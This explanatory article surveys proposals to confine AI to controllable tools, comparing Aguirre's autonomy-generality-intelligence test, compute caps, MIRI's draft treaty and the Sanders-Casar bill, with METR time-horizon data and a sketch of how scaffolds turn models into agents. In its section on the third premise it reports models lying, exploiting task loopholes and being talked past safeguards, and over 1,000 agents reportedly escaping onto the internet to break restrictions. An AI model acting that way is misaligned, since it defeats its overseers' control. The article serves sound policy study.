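# Proposals to restrict AI development to tools and narrow systems

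## What do these proposals want to allow, and what to stop?

Proposals to restrict AI development to tools and narrow systems call for laws and treaties that would let companies keep building AI that people direct and control, but would forbid or delay AI that acts on its own, works across most fields and performs at or above the level of human experts. Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the US Congress have published the main versions since October 2024. The versions disagree about which AI to restrict and for how long, but the main aim of all of them is to prevent superintelligence, usually understood as AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

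### Three systems

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein folds into from its chemical sequence. A chatbot answers questions on many subjects, from proteins to tax law, and a person decides what to do with the answers. An agent might be given the passwords to a company's accounts and told to cut supply costs by a tenth. It would then read invoices, write to suppliers, move money and try another way when something fails, without anyone approving each step.

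AlphaFold is a narrow system because its developers built it for one small family of tasks. The chatbot and the agent are general because they handle many kinds of work, including some that nobody trained them to do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) ties this difference to predictability. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.) No human could foresee all the moves of a strong chess program, but it will predictably only play chess. A general system can also surprise its makers with the range of things it does.

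The chatbot and the agent differ in who acts, which Aguirre treats as a matter of degree. He names three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Tool AI is AI that people can control and that is not high in all three. The chatbot lacks autonomy. A self-driving car is highly autonomous but can only drive, so it can still count as a tool. The agent with the company's passwords may be high in all three, at or above the level of top human experts, which would make it artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Aguirre's sense.

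The chatbot and the agent may well run on the same model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model scores well on its tasks. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer. Engineers measure both in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly as many as all of humanity would do in a billion years if each person did one every five seconds. An inspector can count chips and operations far more easily than measure intelligence, which is the appeal of a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run a model.

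A model becomes an agent largely through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model memory, access to tools such as a web browser, and repeated turns at a problem. A simple scaffold might have one copy of a model draft several solutions to a mathematics problem, a second copy check them and a third write up the best. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run such an "open-weight" model, retrain it or build a new scaffold around it, so a company that releases the weights of a question-answering system cannot stop others from turning it into an agent.

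### From Google Maps to a policy

The idea of tool AI as a safer path goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that humans could live with. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He pointed out that Google Maps was far better than he was at planning routes, yet it only scored the routes and displayed the best one. The driver can reject that route, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

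He put the distinction almost as pseudocode. Both kinds of program start with the same calculation,

$$A^{*}=\arg\max_{A} P(A \mid D),$$

where $D$ is the data the program holds, $A$ ranges over possible actions and $P$ is the quantity to maximise. An agent then carries out $A^{*}$. A tool displays $A^{*}$ to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed that they could do this with nearly all existing software. He suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence in general works the same way.

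Some people had told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents regardless. He answered that a team that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. He didn't develop the idea further, but the programs of 2024 to 2026 are, in effect, attempts to specify those measures.

The best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), begins with an economic argument. If a human reviewer takes up a share $h$ of the time that each decision needs, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of $1/h$. A reviewer who accounts for half the time therefore limits the speedup to a factor of two. The better the AI, the more is lost by keeping the reviewer. The reviewer may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play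 with the help of programs, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes from about 2007, according to Branwen, and some of these mistakes were as trivial as a misclick.

He also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent as well as faster. A program that chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up will learn more efficiently. An agent can also always choose not to act, so with enough experience to learn when that is better, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

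This second argument seems less damaging to a policy of restriction than the economic one. Many of the "actions" Branwen lists, such as attending to one part of an image, take place inside the computation, and a system that performs them can still give its answer to a person. The economic argument is harder to answer, but it is an argument against expecting tools to outcompete agents without regulation. Branwen accepts that regulation might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them never to go away. Anyone who accepts his reasoning has grounds to think that only a binding rule would work, and that firms would always have a motive to evade it.

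For some years general AI stayed tool-like anyway, which Aguirre attributes partly to design and largely to the systems' incompetence. Errors compound, so a 20-step job succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable ($0.97^{20}\approx 0.54$). A 200-step job needs about 99.7% reliability per step to succeed as often. Early chatbots were far too unreliable to be trusted with long chains of action, and by early 2025 the large companies were working hard to change that.

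The physicist Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had by then revived Karnofsky's term "tool AI" for a geopolitical argument. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) attacks the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly to gain a lead over China. Tegmark called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He proposed instead that each country develop tool AI at full speed under national safety standards, like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would not be allowed until its makers could give quantitative safety guarantees. He compared these to the requirement that nuclear reactors have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year.

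The meaning of "tool" changed between 2012 and 2024. For Karnofsky, a tool displayed its results and left people to act on them. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals, and his examples include autonomous driving and today's military AI, some of which plainly acts. This definition is more realistic about what people want from the technology, but a rule that allows tools can't determine which systems are permitted until somebody specifies how a developer shows control.

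By the end of 2024, the Future of Life Institute was promoting Tegmark's contrast between tool AI and AGI in its newsletter. The campaign group ControlAI had published its own program, *A Narrow Path*, that October, and Aguirre's essay followed in March 2025. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a short open letter whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI was previously called the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky had faulted it under that name for steering people toward agents. It now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligent agent. In September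 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought a bill to Congress, which they summarise in the one-page *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### The argument they share

The texts vary in emphasis, and the shortest of them barely argue at all, but one line of reasoning underlies the group:

1. Most of the benefits that people want from AI can come from systems that people control.
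2. The gravest dangers come from systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable at the same time.
3. Nobody yet knows how to control systems of that kind.
4. Governments should therefore permit the controllable systems and stop the others, at least until the third premise ceases to be true.

The first premise has the weakest support. Tegmark cites AlphaFold's Nobel Prize, the road deaths that autonomous driving could prevent and customised education, and concludes that AGI would add little for now. These are good examples of what tools can do, but they do not measure what would be lost without general agents. If Branwen is right that agents are better at thinking as well as acting, that loss could be large. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up some beneficial capabilities, but they think the trade is worth making.

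Scher and colleagues attribute most of the large-scale risks of advanced AI, including economic upheaval, war, biological weapons and mass surveillance, to AI as an increasingly capable tool. They single out systems that stop being passive tools because, in their view, humanity could probably survive those other catastrophes but could not undo one caused by such systems. The second premise therefore ranks dangers by whether people could recover from them, and the systems that the proposals would allow could still do a great deal of harm.

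The evidence for the third premise is mostly a record of failures with weaker systems. Scher and colleagues note that users can still persuade models to ignore their safeguards, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, announcing the Sanders-Casar bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is a sponsor's account, chosen to persuade. Still, if developers lose track of the agents they have, confidence that they can control much stronger ones looks hard to justify. These failures do not show that control is impossible. Aguirre in places calls superhuman general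 AI inherently uncontrollable, but he also takes the more defensible position that humanity may one day choose to build it, once the science and the institutions are ready.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that officials can find the line in practice and that rival states will respect it. Tegmark's suicide race argument is meant to give states a motive to respect it, but it persuades only governments that already believe the third premise. President Trump does not talk as if he believes it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, in the week the sponsors unveiled their bill, he declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

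### Five texts, three kinds of line

| Text | Author and date | What it would prohibit | What stays legal | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI, October 2024 | Superintelligence, and certain routes to it such as AI that improves AI | Other AI, with licences for the more capable systems | About 20 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre, March 2025 | AI high in autonomy, generality and intelligence together; computation above fixed caps | Tool AI, under rules that tighten with risk | Until humanity can proceed safely and decides to |
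| Statement on Superintelligence | Open letter, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everything else, by implication | Until broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI draft agreement | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and research toward superintelligence | Current AI; narrow uses such as self-driving cars | Until safe, potentially decades |
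| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, advanced AI development | AI that is not "advanced" | Ban permanent; pause until a new federal agency has rules in place |

Only Aguirre's essay bases its restrictions directly on the combination of properties that makes an agent dangerous. ControlAI, the open letter and the bill name abilities or outcomes. MIRI's draft counts the operations used in training, so it doesn't separate tools from agents. It would forbid anyone to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, even if the new model only answered questions, but it would let an agent built on an existing model keep running. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want to freeze the general level of ability, and they doubt that anyone can predict the scale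 at which a model becomes dangerous.

Existing agents matter much more now than when most of these texts appeared. In December 2026 companies sell general agents to consumers, and agents do much of the software work at the leading AI laboratories. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the same motive as Branwen: the laboratories make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. In March 2025 Aguirre's table of terms still listed "no current examples" beside full AGI. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

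A legislator would therefore be drawing a line between products already in use, and small differences in wording would decide which ones were restricted. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued that day covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill unveiled three weeks later, as Roll Call describes it, covers systems that exceed human cognition across domains or are capable of destroying humanity. A system that only matched human performance would not meet the first of those criteria. Casar said then that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the summary also directs the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which under the broader wording could plausibly include a model that OpenAI had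 released the same day.

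## Which systems combine too much autonomy, generality and intelligence?

A legal test based on autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a threshold for each. Aguirre sets these thresholds in an appendix to his essay. He calls any system above a threshold "strong" and names systems above and below it.

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or people could easily make it do so | Autonomous vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
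| Generality | It has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

GPT-4 is an OpenAI model from 2023, and o3 is a later one that reasons at length before answering. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without knowing the rules in advance. It plays long games without help, and presumably falls short of strong autonomy only because its moves change nothing outside the game. It is also an odd example of generality, because each trained copy plays only one game even though the learning method is general.

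The threshold for intelligence is below the level of top experts, which is required for full AGI. A system could therefore be strong in all three properties some time before Aguirre would call it full AGI.

### Why the combination matters

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, only humans combined high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine that did the same could replace a worker, while a system without all three could only help. People keep some control over a system that lacks one of these properties. If it can't act by itself, someone has to carry out its advice and may refuse. If it is narrow, its makers know roughly what it might do. If it is no more intelligent than the people around it, they have a fair chance of stopping it, much as societies more or less manage their many clever and wilful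 members.

Tools can still be unsafe. *Keep the Future Human* compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger in its chapter on tools, "Engineering the future," because both can maim their owner but only the tiger is dangerous by nature.

This reasoning explains the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of misuse. An expert virology system could help a terrorist even if it were narrow and only answered questions. Aguirre accepts that regulators should probably treat such a system more strictly than its ratings for autonomy, generality and intelligence suggest.

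### Licensed below the cap, banned above it

The criterion can look like a ban on every system that is high in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre writes of closing the gates to AGI, and the home page for his essay, Keep the Future Human, says that systems high in all three "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

The rules he drafts are more permissive. A developer could build a system strong in all three properties if a national authority approved its safety and security plan before training began and the developer made a detailed safety case before release. The developer would by default be strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm without any proof of fault. The flat prohibition applies to any model that exceeds $10^{27}$ FLOP in training or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in operation, whatever its other properties. A passive question-answering system above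 the cap would therefore be illegal, while an autonomous, general, expert-level agent below it could be legal with a licence.

Aguirre chose this arrangement because he thinks a prohibition should be defined as crisply as possible, and no definition of AGI will get everyone to agree on when it has arrived. Computing operations are easier to count. But he also calls a compute limit a blunt tool, because computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Unless the cap were quite low, developers could probably still build AGI powerful enough to disrupt society without exceeding it. The criterion is meant to cover those systems. He hopes that strict liability would lead companies not to build them until they could make them trustworthy, since their own leaders would bear the risk.

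### Six systems

The table applies his thresholds to six kinds of system. Some of the ratings are his, and others apply his definitions to products he did not discuss.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | Strong | Not strong | Usually not strong |
| AlphaFold | Not strong | Not strong | Strong |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Not strong | Strong if it drives as well as a skilled human |
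| Leading question-answering model, no tools | Disputed | Strong | Strong |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Strong | Strong, though a developer might contest it | Strong |
| Consumer personal agent | Strong | Strong | Disputed |

Narrow systems clearly do not combine all three properties. A bot that bid as well as a professional would count as strong in intelligence as well as autonomy, because the definition judges a narrow system only by what it does best, but it would lack generality if it could only bid. AlphaFold is strong in one property and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so neither the criterion nor the computation cap would restrict it.

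Aguirre would leave self-driving cars under existing regulation. He notes, however, that although driving is nominally a narrow task, a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for public roads. If manufacturers supply that knowledge by installing a general model, the car will be narrow only because its other software limits what the model can do.

Coding tools have become more autonomous since Aguirre's essay listed "advanced coding assistants" among its examples of Tool AI. At that time, a programmer typically read what the assistant proposed. A coding agent in 2026 plans a change, writes the code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. Such an agent doesn't seem narrow, even if its developer claims it only does software, because the underlying model can also discuss law or medicine, and an agent that can write and run programs can do most of what anyone can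 do with a computer.

Generality is probably the least disputed property of these models. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that it "has been achieved", since developers trained every earlier landmark system, from the perceptron to AlphaFold, for a particular purpose. People disagree more about whether the most capable agents amount to AGI. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported that the policy writer Dean Ball had called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least AGI by OpenAI's definition. Others, including the newsletter's editor, Ajeya Cotra, disagreed. OpenAI's definition requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Strength in all three properties requires only that a system match experts across a broad range of tasks, so people on both sides could agree that a model had crossed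 Aguirre's line, and stronger models have come out since Opus 4.5.

Aguirre's proposal is inconsistent about how to measure a system's capability. He gives a capable but limited personal assistant as an example of a system that would escape strict liability, because it is general and autonomous but weak. His liability rules define "weak" as below expert level at the tasks for which the system is intended, but his safety tiers judge a general model by its performance across a broad range of tasks. Suppose a company sells an agent for booking travel and answering mail, and runs it on a model that can also do expert-level mathematics. The company could argue that the agent is weak because it books travel and answers mail below expert level. A regulator who looked at the underlying model would find it strong. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since the agent's owner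 can ask it for much more than travel bookings.

### Can a capable general model stay passive?

A model that has expert knowledge of everything but only answers questions would deliver many of the benefits people want from AI. Aguirre counts such "oracles" among the useful systems his rules would allow, but they may not stay passive.

He lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. Yet in his survey of AI capabilities he notes that language models "can be made agents via wrappers" (scaffolds), and he gave a 90% chance that known techniques of this kind would bring agency up to human level. GPT-4 was a weak agent mostly because it made errors, and a model that seldom errs would be a capable agent in the same scaffold. That model would count as strongly autonomous even before anyone put it in a scaffold, because the criterion covers what a system "can easily be made to perform".

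Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote. He writes that pushing any one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training "myopic" models with a crippled ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both remedies would make the systems less useful. A myopic model would be worse at long proofs as well as long errands, and such an oracle would avoid a doctor's question about how to treat a patient.

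*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build non-agentic AI, but acknowledges that someone could turn such a system into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly query the system for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and add the result to the next query. The system needs no memory of its own because the growing query serves as one.

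They also discuss a subtler problem, which can arise without a scaffold. A forecast can change the event it describes, as a published election forecast might. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if people heard it, so the one the system gives determines what happens. Training the system for long-run accuracy would make this worse, since one way to be accurate is to make the world more predictable.

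Bengio and colleagues propose several defences against this second problem. Developers would train the system on a fixed objective that does not depend on anything its answers cause. The system would keep no memory between questions. Users could ask it for probabilities on the assumption that nobody will ever see the answer. These measures seem well aimed at an agent that might arise inside the model, but they do much less about a scaffold that somebody builds outside it. For that, Bengio and colleagues rely on screening questions and answers for harm, security around the system, and law.

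"General and intelligent but passive" therefore describes how people run a model more than it describes the model itself. A company could keep a model passive while it holds the weights on its own servers and watches for customers who query the model in a loop, but it could hardly do so after publishing the weights.

If anyone can easily turn a sufficiently capable general model into an agent, the autonomy condition exempts none of the most capable general models, and the three-property test shrinks to generality and intelligence. Aguirre could answer that some models are harder to convert than others. His exemption for passive systems requires the developer to make the case that a system would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". The condition would then still reward developers who make conversion difficult, but with current methods few leading models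 would be likely to qualify for the exemption.

### Other places to draw the line

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, opposes full autonomy however intelligent the system is. It sorts systems into five levels by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

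The paper then goes through 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, and concludes that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Its most concrete example is security. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can open security breaches that nobody foresaw. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The paper reviews research, product marketing and case studies, and doesn't measure how much risk each level adds. It accepts semi-autonomous systems and argues that AGI, if anyone builds it, should also remain under some human control.

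A coding agent is a hard case for this line. It belongs at the top of the five levels because its job is to write and run code. But Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to a sealed-off test machine with fixed permissions might not qualify. The levels also ignore ability, so a weak model that writes and runs a ten-line script reaches the highest level, above a superhuman model that selects from powerful existing functions.

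Bengio and colleagues object to agency, which they divide into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They think removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence rather than listing generality separately, so they think people might safely operate narrow agents such as self-driving cars. However, they warn that narrow systems could collude.

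Bengio and colleagues thus split what Aguirre calls autonomy into two things, having goals and being able to act, and this changes the verdict on a chatbot without tools. In their account, a model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals of its own, but companies then train it further on human ratings, which typically gives it some. Taking away its tools limits what it can do but doesn't remove its goals.

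Scientist AI, a proposed alternative, would have no goals and would output only the probabilities of statements. The proposal restricts the system's means of acting as well as its goals, because agency comes in degrees and either safeguard might fail. This looks more robust as a research programme than withholding tools from an ordinary chatbot, but it would be hard to apply as law because a court would have to decide whether a system has goals. The proposal was also far from a product when it appeared, because researchers had tried the underlying methods only on much smaller problems than leading models handle.

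Bans defined by capability alone, such as those in the Statement on Superintelligence and the Sanders-Casar bill, would apply to a system that greatly exceeded humans even if it only answered questions. ControlAI's program also relies on categorical prohibitions, and Aguirre endorses it, though he expects it to need more political will than his own proposal. If capable general models are as easy to convert into agents as he fears, there is a good case for banning systems at the highest level of capability, whether or not they act autonomously. Such a ban would forbid the safe superintelligence that Bengio and colleagues hope a Scientist AI could eventually help people build, at least until the ban was lifted. It would not cover an expert-level agent with a company's passwords, for which Aguirre would require a licence.

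## How could a regulator tell a tool from an agent?

Before a regulator could require a licence for an agent, someone would have to show that the product is strongly autonomous, general and intelligent, and its developer would have a strong incentive to dispute this. Researchers already have measurements relevant to each property, but they designed most of these to track AI progress rather than to settle legal cases. Many of the results also depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

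### Autonomy in hours

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't show how long a model spends working.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

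$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the probability is one half.

A legislator using this measure would have to choose a level of reliability. If $\beta$ were 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours and a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. A business might want 99% reliability before it let a model handle its accounts. A regulator worried about break-ins would care more about the 50% horizon, because an attacker can run an agent again until it succeeds. The 99% horizon is also very hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

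Horizons have grown quickly. The o3 figure in the table comes from a later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The two Claude figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
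|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66 hours) |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks |

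The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could complete nearly all of METR's older tasks. METR considers any figure above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Suppose a law called a system strongly autonomous once its time horizon passed eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves are much less certain. If the times METR uses for how long tasks take people were off by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at eight hours might really have a horizon of three and a half hours, or eighteen. At the current pace, that error equals a little over four months of progress, which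 seems tolerable in a rule meant to take effect at roughly the right time but would be very awkward in a court case about one product.

Doubling the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A threshold of ten minutes would therefore have separated models that hardly differed in ability. Today's leading agents are well beyond that range.

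METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is stronger evidence against extrapolating the curve to office work than against METR's direct measurements of software tasks, but a regulator would presumably care about both.

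A more basic problem with using the time horizon to test autonomy is that it measures competence. A simple trading bot would fail every task in METR's collection, yet Aguirre lists such bots as strongly autonomous because they move money without human approval. Conversely, a model with a long horizon may run in a product that cannot act without permission.

### Autonomy in the code

Other industries grade autonomy by how control is divided between machine and human. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these schemes. The levels for driving depend on where the vehicle may operate, which parts of the driving it handles, and who takes over when something goes wrong. Schemes for medical robots and aircraft similarly depend on the environment, task difficulty and human oversight. Some researchers sort AI systems by whether a person is in the loop,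 on the loop or off it, which roughly means approving the system's actions, supervising them or doing neither.

Cihon and colleagues turned these ideas into a method for scoring an agent from its source code, without running it. They chose five attributes and gave each three levels. The table shows the lowest and highest level of each.

| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|
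| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code it writes |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet, memory and computation | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | The developer fixes the sequence of steps | No limit on the number of exchanges |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

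Three researchers then scored ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. Eight of the ten received the highest rating for actions, and seven never consulted the user while working. Agreement between the raters was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks, so the raters often disagreed about what an application could do. This is a serious weakness, because an official would first need to know what a system can do.

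Human involvement was easier to rate but easier to fake. In two of the applications, one component consulted a person while other components did the work without consulting anyone, so an inspector with a checklist could record a human in the loop. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several searches, and suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

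Inspecting code takes few resources and doesn't require running a dangerous agent. But it doesn't show how capable the model is. The same scaffold would get the same score with GPT-4 as with a 2026 model, so a regulator would also need to measure the model's competence.

### Generality and intelligence

Aguirre's definition of strong generality combines breadth with an ability to learn new tasks, and no single test covers both well.

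The best attempt to score breadth is probably *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They take a well-educated adult as the standard and divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs and document search as workarounds that hide this gap. That makes sense in a study of machine cognition, but a regulator should probably count such workarounds as part of a system's abilities, because if a file of notes lets an agent carry on a job for a week, it hardly matters whether the model remembers anything by itself.

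European law has a cruder indicator. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The presumption does not hold if the model can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. This test would be easy to apply, but it cannot distinguish among chatbots, because the leading models of early 2025 had already used at least a hundred times that much computation.

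ARC-AGI-3 tests learning rather than breadth. It places a system in simple turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn new tasks, as Aguirre's definition requires. Marcus (2026) points out in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the result isn't quite proof of generality, and he expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended work in the real world.

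A high score on ARC-AGI-3 may not require a general system. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on this test with 72.56%, using software that anyone can download and run offline. A program designed to win a contest of small games may be able to do little else. A law that relied on this test alone could classify a narrow system as general.

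Intelligence seems the easiest property to test, since an examiner can set models and experts the same tasks, but the result depends on which tasks are chosen. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where Hong works, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A developer could cite Hong's result to argue that its product falls short of expert level across a broad range of tasks, while an official could cite the coding results to argue the opposite, and Aguirre's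 wording wouldn't settle the dispute.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel avoid some of these disputes in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) by giving each agent a profile instead of a single label. They grade it on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how far the agent can perceive and change its surroundings, and goal complexity is how well it can break a large aim into parts and pursue them. Efficacy is the most useful addition for a regulator because it depends heavily on what people let the agent access. If a company withdraws an agent's access to payments, its efficacy falls while its generality stays the same. A profile would help an official choose a remedy, though legislators would still have to decide which profiles to restrict.

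### How a scaffold makes an agent

By itself, a language model receives text and produces text. A scaffold that turns it into an agent can be very short:

```
notes = the user's goal
repeat until the model reports that it has finished:
    reply = model(notes)
    add reply to notes
    if reply requests an action, and permissions allow it:
        result = carry out the action
        add result to notes
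```

Take the agent that a company tells to cut its supply costs by a tenth.

1. The loop sends the goal to the model, which replies with a request to open last year's invoices.
2. A tool, which is an ordinary piece of software connected to the accounts, opens them.
3. The scaffold adds the invoices to the notes, which serve as the agent's memory.
4. On the next pass the model sees that one supplier is expensive and writes a message asking for a discount.
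5. The permissions determine what happens to the message. The program may send it, hold it for a manager's approval or refuse.

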